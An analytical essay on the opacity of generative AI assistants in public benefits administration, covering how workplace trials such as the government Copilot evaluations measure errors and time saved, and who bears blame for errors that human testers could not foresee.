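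Of the older accounts, Beisbart's is closest to interpretative opacity, but it concerns humans in general rather than one employee. He frames it this way because, if opacity depended on what a particular person wanted to know, a process would stop being opaque to anyone who didn't care how it worked. The working definitions avoid that result because they refer to what the task requires, and the specialist needs the right backdating limit whether or not she is curious about the assistant.

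The sociologist Jenna Burrell sorted opacity into three forms by cause in 2016. Virginia Tech's *Reading Group Summary* (2019) of her article describes the first two as deliberate secrecy, by which companies or governments protect themselves, and technical illiteracy, since reading and writing code is a specialised skill. The third, in the wording Creel quotes, is a mismatch between human-scale reasoning and "mathematical optimization in high-dimensionality", in which a model may adjust billions of values at once.

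Burrell's causes cut across the three kinds. Each of them can produce each kind, as these examples from benefits work show:

| Cause | Epistemic opacity | Interpretative opacity | Operational opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The vendor won't name its training data | The vendor hides a scoring formula | The vendor changes the model without notice |
| Technical illiteracy | The tester doesn't know that the tool searches an index | She can't read the published code | She doesn't know that a long conversation may lose its beginning |
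| Scale and complexity | Nobody can list what the weights retained | Nobody can restate the computation as reasons | Nobody can work out in advance what a rewording will do |

An agency needs both classifications. Burrell's helps it choose a remedy, since a contract clause can end secrecy but can't remove the opacity that comes from a system's scale. The division into epistemic, interpretative and operational opacity describes what the tester is missing. An agency that knows only that its staff "lack transparency" can't tell whether to renegotiate the contract, run a course or restrict the tool to simpler tasks.

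Creel sets aside opacity that comes from secrecy or lack of skill and considers only the opacity that skilled people still face. She divides transparency into three forms, according to what a person knows about the system. *Functional* transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. *Structural* transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. *Run* transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data. Like Greif, she finds no necessary connection between her forms, although work on one sometimes improves another.

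Run transparency would help the specialist most. With a full record of the run, the specialist could see which passages reached the model and whether the server's workload had affected the rounding. Run transparency would therefore reduce both epistemic and operational opacity, even though Creel treats it as a single form of transparency.

*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) classifies opacity by who lacks the knowledge and whether they could gain it. Under *shallow* opacity, the people affected don't know what a system does, but the institution could find out. Müller's example is a bank that tells a customer only that "the system has decided". Under *standard* opacity, the experts don't know either, and under *deep* opacity, they cannot know what the system might do. Müller's concern here is data protection. No one can guarantee that an anonymised dataset will stay anonymous, because no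 one knows what future methods, or a combination with other data, might reveal.

A tester can meet all three levels in one week. The contents of the index are opaque to her in the shallow sense, because an administrator could list them. The model's preference for the old circular is standard opacity. If the agency plans to let the assistant search anonymised case notes and asks her whether anyone could identify the applicants, both she and the vendor face deep opacity. She can use Müller's levels, but not Choroszewicz's labels, to judge when it is worth asking somebody else.

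The most confusing overlap in vocabulary comes from research on government. *Artificial intelligence in government* (Straub, Morgan and colleagues, 2022) sorts 107 terms from the literature into operational, epistemic and normative domains and defines a standard for each. *Operational fitness* is the degree to which a system meets codified standards for how it should be built and work in its setting, and can be expected to outperform other agents at a given task. *Epistemic completeness* is the degree to which the available information about a system meets codified standards of knowledge sharing.

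These are standards for a system to meet, whereas epistemic and operational opacity describe a person's position. A vendor could publish exemplary documentation and get the top grade for epistemic completeness even if last month's circular was still missing from the agency's index. The middle grade, "dispersed", is closest to the tester's situation. It applies when the information exists but the people affected do not share it equally.

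### Is operational opacity a lack of control?

Straub and colleagues' classification also supports an objection to Choroszewicz's list. They place opacity in the epistemic domain, with interpretability, and put controllability and predictability in the operational domain. Opacity concerns what a person can see or understand, not what she can control. A bus passenger in the front seat, for example, can see the road and the driver's hands but has no control over the bus. On this view, "operational opacity" is a misleading name for a lack of control, which leaves only two kinds of opacity.

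The objection holds in some cases. Suppose the specialist knows that a lower temperature setting would make the assistant's answers more uniform, but the IT department has locked the setting. Nothing relevant is hidden from her, so it would be odd to call the lock a form of opacity. Choroszewicz also lists as a separate finding in the highlights that testers' control doesn't match their accountability. If operational opacity were merely a lack of control, this finding would largely repeat the one about operational opacity.

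The best reply is that people often lack control of a tool because they lack knowledge of it. Suppose two specialists have identical accounts and permissions. One has run a template 200 times and knows that it gives the right limit in about 98% of cases. The other has just opened the assistant for the first time. Both can type whatever they like, so neither has more power over the tool in the ordinary sense. But only the first can use it reliably, because she knows what her prompts will produce. The second lacks that knowledge, so "opacity" is a reasonable word for her problem.

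Other writers have used "opacity" in a similar way. Müller quotes Surden and Williams, for whom "technological opacity" includes behaviour that users find hard to predict. Greif reports that Facchini and Termine define "link opacity" as a lack of the information needed to explain, predict and control a phenomenon. That phenomenon is whatever the model represents, such as rent arrears, and not the software, so their term gives weaker support than it seems to.

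A person can be able to predict a tool's answers without being able to explain them, or the reverse. This answers the objection that operational opacity (not knowing what a tool will do) is just interpretative opacity (not knowing why it does things). The specialist with the tested template can predict the answer but can't explain it. Suppose an engineer then established that a surge of other users' requests had changed yesterday's answer from "one" to "three". The specialist would have an explanation, but she still couldn't predict tomorrow's answer, because she can't see how busy the server is.

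The reply works only if operational opacity means being unable to predict the effects of one's own actions. Being unable to operate or control the tool, the second half of the working definition, is then a consequence of operational opacity and isn't enough by itself to establish it. Locked settings, missing permissions and known error rates no longer count, although they can cause a tester just as much trouble. A specialist who knows that the assistant will misstate the limit in one letter out of ten faces no operational opacity in this sense, even if she can't prevent the error because she isn't allowed to edit the letters.

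## What a workplace trial can show about an opaque tool

A claims specialist can know that an assistant misstates the limit in one letter out of ten only if somebody has checked the letters and counted the errors. A trial gives the agency a chance to do that. If the specialist compares 50 of the assistant's answers with the guidance and finds five wrong, the agency has learned that the tool makes such errors fairly often. It is harder to say what the agency has learned if all 50 are right.

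### What a clean record proves

Let *p* be the assistant's true error rate, the share of all such cases that it gets wrong. It gets a randomly chosen case right with probability 1 − *p*. If the cases are independent, the probability that it gets all *n* right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A high error rate makes a clean record unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives, the upper limit at 95% confidence, therefore satisfies

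(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

For 50 cases, the upper limit on the error rate is 3/50, or 6% (the exact equation gives 5.8%). So after 50 cases without an error, the agency could still see up to about 600 errors in its next 10,000 cases.

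The true error rate may be far lower than 6%, or even zero. But an assistant that gets 2% of cases wrong would still get all 50 right about 36% of the time, since 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36. With 50 cases, the specialist can rule out a very bad tool but can't tell a good one from an excellent one. She would need 300 cases without an error to lower the limit to 1%, and 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

Even these limits hold only if the cases are independent and representative and she has checked each one fully. Suppose her 50 questions cover only ten topics, and the assistant either always succeeds or always fails on a given topic. She then has only ten independent observations, and the assistant could be failing on up to about 26% of topics. If she notices only half of the assistant's errors, 50 apparently clean cases are compatible with an error rate of about 12%. Missed errors are a serious worry with summaries,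 where the error may be a missing fact.

### How opacity weakens the result

Epistemic opacity makes it hard to choose representative cases, because the specialist doesn't know which documents are missing. Suppose the collection lacks the guidance on students, and the assistant gets half of the questions about them wrong but everything else right. Students make up 2% of applicants in spring, when the trial takes place, and 20% in autumn. The error rate in spring is then 1%, so a trial of 50 questions will more likely than not show no errors (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). In autumn the error rate is 10%, well above the supposed limit of 6%. If the specialist had known about the gap, she could have included more students in the trial.

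Interpretative opacity prevents the specialist from generalising to new kinds of case. Suppose all 50 applicants applied within a month of moving in. The old three-month limit on backdating and the new one-month limit then lead to the same payment, so the assistant gets every case right whichever rule it uses. These results don't show how it would handle somebody who moved in two months before applying. Since the specialist can't see which rule the assistant used, she has to look for cases in which the two rules give different results. She should count those cases separately, because cases chosen for their difficulty don't show how often the assistant errs in ordinary work.

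Because of operational opacity, the employee may not know which of her results still apply. If the vendor replaces the model after the 30th of 50 cases, only the last 20 are evidence about the current tool, and 20 cases without an error are compatible with an error rate as high as about 14%. If nobody tells her about the change, she will count all 50 cases and believe the error rate is at most 6%.

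### Net time saved

Most agencies adopt these tools to save time, so a trial also has to show whether they do. A simple account for one letter is

net time saved = drafting time saved − checking time − (error rate × correction time)

The error rate here is the share of letters that still contain an error after the specialist checks them. If she finds a mistake before sending the letter, the time she spends on it counts as checking time.

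Suppose a letter takes an employee 20 minutes to write without the AI assistant and six with it, which saves 14 minutes. She then spends five minutes checking it. After checking, 2% of letters still contain an error, which takes five hours (300 minutes) to fix because somebody has to reopen the case, recalculate the payment and deal with the applicant's complaint. The net saving is 14 − 5 − (0.02 × 300) = 3 minutes per letter, much less than the 14 minutes she notices at her desk.

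With these figures, the agency breaks even at an error rate of 3%, since 0.03 × 300 = 9. Fifty letters without an error can't rule out a loss, because the true error rate could still be 6%, at which the agency would lose nine minutes per letter. Ruling out a loss would take about 100 letters without an error.

Careless checking can make a tool appear to save more time than it does. If the specialist skims each letter for a minute and 5% go out with an error, the agency loses two minutes per letter (14 − 1 − 15). But in a diary she would record a saving of 13 minutes, compared with nine when she checked properly. The diary would leave out the time spent on corrections because another unit makes them months later. A three-month trial may end before the first complaint arrives.

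Specialists also make mistakes without an assistant, so the error rate in the formula should be the increase over the rate for letters written by hand. If the assistant reduces errors, the last term becomes a gain. The formula also leaves out the burden on the applicant.

### Trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot

The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes the largest of the British trials. The service, which leads digital work across British government, provided licences to 20,000 employees in 12 organisations from the end of September to the end of December 2024. Towards the end it surveyed them, and 7,115 replied. On average they reported saving 26 minutes a day, which would come to 13 working days a year, but 17% noticed no clear saving.

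Respondents estimated how much time they saved each day, and nobody timed their work. They chose a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour", and the analysts used the middle of each range and counted the highest as 60 minutes. The analysts had no comparison group and could not establish how people spent the time they saved. Because each respondent gave a single estimate, it is unclear whether people subtracted the time they spent checking the tool's output. Microsoft added functions during the trial, so early and late users did not test quite the same tool.

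Some of the less publicised findings are more useful to someone like the claims specialist. Participants tried Copilot agents, assistants connected to an organisation's own data, and found that the agents had difficulty identifying which documents in a folder they had used for an answer. A trial can reveal a problem like this in a few attempts, without statistics. In a statement published as the UK Parliament's *AI in Government* (2025), the government told Parliament that the experiment had used "a robust methodology", which fairly describes the survey's size but not its design.

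An earlier Australian trial has similar weaknesses. The Digital Transformation Agency distributed more than 5,765 licences between January and June 2024, mostly to learn how Copilot might affect work across the public service. It did not assign them at random, and it acknowledges that volunteers may have biased the results. The agency reports that by the end, 86% wanted to keep using Copilot, but only one in three used it daily.

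Participants estimated that they saved about an hour a day on some tasks. The Decoder, in *Australian government pilots Microsoft Copilot with mixed results*, reports that more than 2,000 people gave feedback, but that some questions received only a few hundred answers and the table of time savings is based on 330 respondents. An hour a day is hard to reconcile with the low rate of daily use, unless those 330 were mostly regular users or were counting only the days they used the tool. In the same trial, 69% said they worked faster and 7% said they lost time to checking.

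Australia's Treasury ran a separate evaluation. iTnews reports in *Treasury M365 Copilot review estimates 13-minute efficiency gain* that 62% of participants saved time on basic administrative work, although the trial "did not quantify time savings". The evaluators calculated that an employee on a typical salary would cover the cost of a licence by moving about 13 minutes a week to more valuable work. That calculation covers only the licence, and a single error that took five hours to correct would cancel about 23 weeks of such savings.

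### What happens when somebody measures

*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), from the Department for Business and Trade, came closer to a net figure. The department issued 1,000 licences for October to December 2024, about 70% to volunteers and 30% to randomly chosen staff. It then asked participants to record in a diary for a week how long each task took with Copilot and how long it would have taken without it. The department analysed 300 diaries, a 32% response rate, which described 1,424 uses of the tool.

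The analysts made two useful adjustments. They counted the time an employee spent on a task as a loss if she didn't use Copilot's output, or if she did the task only because she had Copilot. Generating an image, for example, seemed to save an hour and a half on average, but the adjustments turned that into a loss of half an hour.

The department also observed 11 people doing short tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst scored the accuracy of their work from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used the tool. The table shows these observations alongside the diary estimates.

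| Task | Diary: hours saved | Diary: hours saved after adjustments | Observed minutes, with and without Copilot | Accuracy score, with and without Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 | 25:01 and 20:33 | 1.5 and 2.7 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0.0 | 10:47 and 18:30 | 1.5 and 5.0 |
| Summarising research or reports | 1.6 | 0.8 | 12:37 and 41:34 | 4.0 and 2.5 |
| Emails | 0.2 | 0.2 | 7:30 and 7:43 | 4.3 and 4.0 |

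For summaries, the observations support the diaries: Copilot users were much faster and also more accurate. For data analysis, diary writers believed that Copilot saved them time, but the people observed using it were slower and less accurate. For presentations, measuring time alone would be misleading, because Copilot users finished almost eight minutes sooner but their slides were far less accurate.

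Each group had only two or three people, so one skilled or careless participant could have changed any of these averages, and the department treats them only as a supplement to the diaries. The averages still show that employees' impressions can contradict measured performance, so an agency can't assume that collecting many impressions will make up for not measuring performance.

When the department asked in the diaries whether people had encountered false or misleading information presented as fact, 22% said yes and 43% said no. The rest were unsure, did not answer or had not used the tool. A "no" does not show that the tool was accurate, because some users told interviewers that they did not check every output and so could have missed errors, and those who only had Copilot polish the tone of an email gave it few opportunities to invent anything.

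The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had increased productivity, and colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement. This is weak evidence against a benefit, because productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation and the department collected little data on it.

### A comparison group

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), the most recent of these evaluations, has a proper comparison group, although it relies on self-reports. In February and March 2025, it surveyed 1,716 employees with a licence and 2,535 without about how long they spent on eight routine tasks. It then compared the two groups' answers, adjusting for differences such as grade, age and type of job.

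The headline result is that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day, but the estimate was between 10 and 12 minutes before the analysts adjusted for people's interest in AI. They reason that enthusiasts would spend longer on these tasks without Copilot, so the unadjusted estimate understates the benefit. However, users reported their initial interest after months of using the tool, and a good experience may have led them to remember being keener than they were. The department acknowledges this problem. A range of 10 to 19 minutes seems a fairer summary than 19.

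It is also unclear what the 19 minutes measure. The department estimated separate savings for the eight tasks, from nine minutes for meeting notes to 26 for finding information. These average 19.4 minutes, so the headline figure appears to be the average saving per task rather than the total per day. Yet the eight savings add up to 155 minutes, while only 30% of users said they saved more than an hour a day. The survey's broad time ranges may have distorted the task estimates.

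Licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, and the department had no measurements from before the trial. Frontline staff, such as those in Jobcentres, received no licences. The trial therefore provides little evidence about claims work, where an error can change somebody's income. Some users described the effort of checking. One had to go back and verify that the material was relevant, and concluded that it would have been better to do the job manually from the start.

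None of the three British evaluations followed finished work for long enough to count the errors that surfaced later, so their data can't supply the last term of the formula. A benefits agency could count these errors with fewer participants. It could toss a coin for each application to decide whether the specialist uses the assistant, and log the time she takes. A colleague who doesn't know which letters involved the assistant would then check them all, and the agency would record corrections for another six months. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%, it would need about 430 letters in each group, which is a lot of checking but far less work than managing 20,000 licences.

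### A Finnish project that kept going

Better measurement helps only if a bad result can end the project. For *AI innovation at the boundaries* (2026), Choroszewicz and Rannisto spent nearly a year and a half following the team that developed the tool for claims specialists mentioned earlier, a generative AI tool in a Finnish public organisation. The project continued despite persistent problems with the tool's accuracy, precision and consistency.

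The researchers identified nine justifications that the team and its allies used to keep the project going. According to the University of Eastern Finland, five concerned the tool itself: that it would make work more efficient, save money, improve employees' well-being and lead to fairer treatment of citizens, and that people wanted it. The other four defended the way the team worked, presenting speed, bold initiative and experimentation as good in themselves and setbacks as a normal part of innovation.

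The promises of efficiency, well-being and fairness were especially persuasive together. Managers could expect faster and more consistent decisions, claims specialists less mental strain, and citizens more equal treatment. Choroszewicz and Rannisto suggest that this combination suited a Nordic welfare state, where people expect public organisations to perform efficiently, protect workers and treat citizens equally. It also made the project hard to criticise, because someone who questioned the tool's accuracy could appear to oppose relief for overworked colleagues, even though an inaccurate tool would not provide that relief.

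These justifications mostly described a tool that did not exist yet, and a promise of fairer decisions from a future version can't be tested yet. Demand for the tool also often took the place of evidence of its value. The Copilot trials could lead to the same mistake, because it is much easier to report that 86% of participants want to continue than to find out whether their work has improved.

Choroszewicz and Rannisto also describe who had the power to judge the tool. The innovators formed alliances with managers and consultants, and set up meetings, experiments and forms of reporting that brought resources to the project. They had a more competitive relationship with the claims specialists, whose frontline work had strict routines and little tolerance for risk. The innovators had more freedom to experiment, so the two groups judged results by different standards, and the innovators asserted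 their authority over how the tool should develop.

When the tool did not deliver what the innovators had promised, they redefined success to depend less on the tool's performance than on employees' AI skills and "AI readiness". If a claims specialist got a wrong answer from the tool, it could now count as evidence that the office needed more training rather than that the tool didn't work.

Opacity made it easier to attribute a wrong answer to the specialist's prompt, which would have been difficult if the team had traced the error to the search software. The team came to treat failure as normal and as a reason to invest more time and money in learning.

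The study is strong evidence of how a project can survive repeated failure, because the researchers heard these arguments as people made them, rather than relying on participants' later recollections. It is weaker evidence about other projects. Choroszewicz says in the university's announcement that generative AI projects in public administration "often" continue for such reasons, but one project can't establish how often. The researchers also didn't set out to measure whether the tool was improving, so a defender could claim that they left before the investment paid off.

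### When early failure is part of learning

Such a defender could reasonably argue that new tools usually work badly at first, and that an agency that stopped at the first wrong answer would never adopt anything. A missing circular is easy to add, and employees improve too. Users at the Department for Work and Pensions reported that they gradually learned to write clearer prompts, mostly by trial and error, and that these gave better answers. In the Department for Business and Trade's pilot, people who had spent at least two hours teaching themselves were more satisfied than those who had spent less, though this doesn't show that their work was more accurate.

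The Finnish team's explanations may have been partly right. Document formats do affect how well software can search, and a vague question can produce a bad answer from a good tool. But such explanations are always available. If a tool fails after a training course, a team can say the course was too short. If it fails again after a longer course, the team can blame the documents, and after that it can say a better model is coming.

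A failed test teaches the team something if it rules out an explanation. Suppose the team believes that badly formatted circulars cause most of the errors. Before reformatting them, it should write down how much it expects the error rate to fall, because without a prediction it could describe any result as progress. If it predicts a fall from 20% to 10% and the rate stays at 20%, it has learned that formatting was not the main cause.

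The same kind of trial can test the claim that users lack skill. The agency could train half of the specialists, chosen at random, and have both halves put the same questions to the assistant. If the trained specialists get as many wrong answers as the others, lack of training was not the problem, or at least this course doesn't solve it. If they do better but still get too many wrong answers, the tool isn't ready for this office, because it has to work for the agency's current employees after the amount of training the agency can provide. The calculation of net time should include the hours they spend on the course.

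### A stopping rule

The agency should decide before the trial what result would end it. By the time the results arrive, people have put their time and reputations into the project and are tempted to change the threshold.

The rule for ending a trial should depend on the tool's results. The agency may never find out why an opaque tool fails, so a rule that requires a diagnosis may never take effect. If the tool answers questions about backdating, for example, trained specialists might ask it 100 questions chosen at random from last month's applications. If more than ten answers are wrong, the team may change one thing, predict the effect and test again with 100 new questions. The trial ends after three failed tests.

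The number of questions matters as much as the threshold. An assistant with a true error rate of 20% has about a 0.6% chance of passing one of these tests, and a 1.7% chance of passing at least one of three. An assistant with an error rate of 5% has a 99% chance of passing the first test. If the team instead uses only 20 questions, allows two errors and tests after each of five changes, the assistant with the 20% error rate has a 68% chance of passing at least once by luck, even if none of the changes improves it.

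An agency may consider ten errors in 100 cases far too many for decisions about people's income. It might want an error rate below 1%, and therefore require the assistant to handle 300 cases without an error. But an assistant with an error rate of 0.5%, which meets the standard, would pass this test only 22% of the time. To avoid rejecting good tools, the agency would have to allow a few errors in a larger sample and pay for the additional checking. If it can't afford this, it can't establish that the tool is accurate enough for that task, and should try it on a task where errors do less harm.

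The agency also needs a rule for serious harm. If the assistant sends a wrong decision to an applicant without anyone's approval, the trial should pause at once, whatever the average error rate. In the Finnish project, the people who wanted the tool to succeed had too much influence over what counted as success, so somebody outside the project team should apply both rules, with claims specialists marking the answers.

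An agency loses little by ending a trial under a fixed rule, even if a better model arrives soon afterward. Models improve quickly, and a tool that fails in March may pass in September. The agency can keep the test procedure, put a fresh set of questions to the new model, and reopen the trial if the result is good enough. In the meantime, the specialists don't have to use a tool on real applicants after it has failed its tests.

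## Who should answer for errors that testers could not foresee or prevent

During a trial, some of the tool's errors end up in letters that claims specialists sign. Suppose the assistant gives a wrong answer about backdating, and as a result the agency overpays an applicant two months of housing allowance. When the agency asks for the money back, the applicant asks who made the mistake. The specialist sent the letter, but she didn't choose the assistant, build its search or maintain its collection of circulars.

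### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that a person can absorb the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash and absorbs force that would otherwise injure the driver. Unlike the car's crumple zone, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the human's expense.

Elish developed the idea from famous accidents. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, shut down automatically after its cooling system failed. A relief valve then jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the core melted.

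Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. But the pipe that workers were unclogging when the accident began had caused trouble for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen to keep the reactor running.

The other main case is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control, and one of them raised the nose until the plane stalled. The stall warning then became misleading. It stopped when the nose was so high that the computer treated its readings as invalid, and it came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose and the readings became valid again.

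American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun to replace them. Elish also points out that, under certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. This autopilot had not malfunctioned by that standard, so only the pilots were left to blame.

Elish criticizes public accounts for concentrating on the last people to act and neglecting the designers, managers and regulators who had set the conditions. She doesn't claim that the operators and pilots did nothing wrong. The operators did switch off the pumps, and the pilots had enough information to recover.

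She expected self-driving cars to create more such cases. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had misidentified the pedestrian, and the Volvo's built-in safety features, which would probably have stopped the car, were disabled in autonomous mode. Days later, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that he might seek charges against the safety driver. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Police believed the driver had been watching a television show, so she was not an innocent scapegoat, but her job was to stay alert while supervising software that rarely required her to intervene.

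Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, a software fault made the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, report that it had delivered no dose, so technicians repeated the treatment and patients received massive overdoses. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish thinks the timing helped the technicians, because investigators had already found the fault when the accidents became public, almost two years after the first overdose.

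An error in a benefit letter also takes a long time to discover, but nobody will spend months investigating one overpaid housing allowance. If the letter is the only evidence easily available, the blame may stay with the person who signed it. However, a specialist usually has time to check a circular, whereas the Air France pilots had about four minutes to respond.

### The five mechanisms

Choroszewicz found five mechanisms that make Finnish testers answer for errors they could not foresee or prevent. One is the assumption that a human oversees the tool and is liable for what it produces. An agency can write this assumption into its guidelines in a single line, such as "the employee always checks the answer", without giving the claims specialist any time, documents or authority to check with. A heading in *AI redefines risk but are we managing it right*, an article from Finland's State Treasury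 (Valtiokonttori), reads "Expertise is changing, responsibility is not". This may well be correct as a statement of law, but if expertise changes, what an employee can take responsibility for may change too.

Immature tools also come with the label "sparring buddies". People expect a sparring partner to give them something to argue with, not to be right, so the label excuses the tool's errors in advance. If the specialist copies a wrong limit into a letter, her manager can say that she was supposed to use the assistant for ideas.

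Organisations leave users to learn by trial and error. A specialist who spends an afternoon on failed prompts may think she is just learning slowly, and unless somebody records her attempts, the organisation never uses them as evidence about the tool.

Testers also lack evidence to defend themselves, because developers disclose little about how they build these tools. If the specialist suspects that an update last week caused the error but can't find out whether the tool was updated, she can't show that the fault lay elsewhere.

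Choroszewicz calls the remaining mechanism "persuasive fallibility". When a tool's errors are convincing, users have to be vigilant about every answer, not just those that look doubtful. Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* makes a similar complaint about AI products in general. It cites a study in which AI assistants misrepresented news content 45% of the time, and argues that designers still give them a confident and persuasive tone.

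Choroszewicz reports the mechanisms and the three kinds of opacity as separate findings. The links in the table below are an interpretation and not part of her results.

| Mechanism | Kind of opacity most involved | Possible link |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed human oversight and liability | All three | Overseeing a tool takes knowledge that testers lack |
| Immature tools marketed as "sparring buddies" | Interpretative | A conversational tool invites questions about its reasons, but its explanations may be unfaithful |
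| Trial-and-error learning left to users | Operational | Attempts teach little when identical requests get different answers |
| Limited transparency of development | Epistemic | Testers can't find out what the system contains |
| Persuasive fallibility and the burden of vigilance | Epistemic and interpretative | A wrong answer looks as well founded as a right one |

Opacity is least closely linked to assumed oversight and liability, because managers decide whether testers are responsible for a tool's errors. An agency could make its employees liable even for the errors of a fully transparent calculator. Reducing opacity would therefore help testers but would not by itself stop an agency from blaming them.

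### An argument about fairness

Choroszewicz concludes that testers' control over the tools doesn't match their accountability. The following argument would explain why that is unfair:

1. A person is fairly answerable for an error only if she could have foreseen and prevented it.
2. Epistemic, interpretative and operational opacity take away much of a tester's ability to foresee and prevent a tool's errors.
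3. Organisations make testers answerable for these errors anyway.
4. So organisations make testers answerable for some errors for which they are not fairly answerable.

The premise about foresight is too broad because "answerable" has more than one meaning. Somebody has to correct the applicant's payment and explain what happened, even if nobody could have foreseen the error. The specialist may be the right person to write that explanation. Foresight matters when the agency asks whether she deserves blame or should bear the cost.

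The tool's opacity alone doesn't excuse the specialist, even from blame. Officials owe applicants care whatever tools they use. A driver in fog can't foresee a particular pedestrian, but people expect her to slow down because she can't see. The specialist likewise knows that assistants sometimes give outdated limits, even if she doesn't know that this answer is wrong. If she has time to check the circular and doesn't, the assistant's opacity makes her carelessness worse.

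This reply works only if the specialist can slow down. Suppose her manager assumes the assistant saves 14 minutes per letter and raises her target accordingly, leaving no time for a five-minute check. Unlike the driver in fog, who chooses her own speed, the specialist can then check properly only by missing her target. She should be judged on whether she took reasonable care in the conditions her agency set, and the agency has to answer for those conditions.

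The premise about opacity has a different problem, because people can check an output without seeing inside the system. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, call this functional evaluation. In their example, a system highlights the disputed points in two documents, and a person can compare those points with the documents even if nobody understands the system's computation. They argue that such checks are always feasible in a bureaucracy as long as people can read the laws that go in and the decisions that come out.

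For a question about backdating, they are right, but their own example shows why "feasible" is a weak standard. Checking the highlighted points shows whether each one is really in dispute, but finding what the system missed, as with omissions from a summary, would require reading both documents in full. A check can therefore be possible in principle even if no agency will pay for it on every case.

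Some errors will also get past a careful specialist. Suppose she handles 40 outputs a day, 220 days a year, the assistant gets 2% of them wrong, and she catches 90% of its errors. The assistant then makes 176 errors a year (8,800 × 0.02), and she misses about 18 of them, without being able to tell in advance which ones.

Her agency can't predict individual errors either, but it can predict roughly how many there will be. It can also reduce the number by giving her more time, adding a second check or not using the assistant for some tasks. By the argument's own standard, these errors were largely foreseeable and preventable, but mostly by the agency.

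### How well people catch errors

The figure of 90% may be too high, because people tend to rely too much on automated advice, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that alerted them to events. The aid missed a few events. Students with the aid responded correctly to those events 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. A claims specialist who relies on a summary is in a similar position when the summary leaves out the hospital letter.

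Generative AI can mislead experienced professionals too. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 758 management consultants took part. One task was a business problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong in a convincing way, because solving it required combining a spreadsheet with details from interviews. Consultants were right about 84% of the time without GPT-4, about 70% with it, and only 60% if they had also received a short introduction to prompting. Newer models would probably solve this problem, but the result still counts against the idea that a brief course makes people better at noticing errors.

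The evidence on public officials is less discouraging. Schmitz and Bryson warn that some bureaucrats trust AI outputs indiscriminately. They also cite *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023), which reports three Dutch experiments with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Participants received advice that conflicted with other information and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments.

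In the experiment with 904 participants, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. This pattern, called selective adherence, did not appear in the largest experiment, whose participants were civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made the civil servants more alert. Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm.

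Participants deferred no more to an algorithm than to an expert, but people can defer too much to both, so these results don't show that civil servants catch most errors. The advice was also a brief prediction rather than a page of fluent text.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) comes closer to measuring whether officials notice errors, because it examined real decisions. At the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, a technical fault had caused the screening tool to show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They also had the caller's report and the county's records, which probably explains much of their success. This is a reason to show testers the original documents before or alongside the assistant's answer.

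Even so, checking may get worse over a long trial. Elish cites research in which pilots became less attentive as automation increased and lost skills they no longer practised. The National's *When AI lightens the workload, decisions get heavier* (2026), an opinion piece, describes an invented caseworker who accepts one sound recommendation after another and gradually reads the notes less closely. When she gets a request from someone who missed a deadline while in hospital, she accepts the recommended refusal. The example isn't evidence, but it describes a problem that a one-hour experiment can't detect.

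### Whether testers are in fact blamed

The premise that organisations make testers answerable has the weakest evidence. Choroszewicz writes that users "effectively absorb the burden of ethical and operational oversight and liability". But a burden of vigilance is extra work and worry, which is not the same as a reprimand, a lost promotion or a bill for damages. Elish's cases don't support the premise either, because she studied how the press and official reports assigned blame after famous accidents, and explicitly excluded legal liability.

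Finnish law protects employees from some of the financial risk. Under the Tort Liability Act, the employer is normally liable for damage that an employee causes at work, and the employee owes nothing if her negligence was only slight. However, an official can face criminal liability for a negligent breach of official duty unless the breach is minor. A specialist who sends one wrong letter after a reasonable check faces little risk under either rule, although she may not know that.

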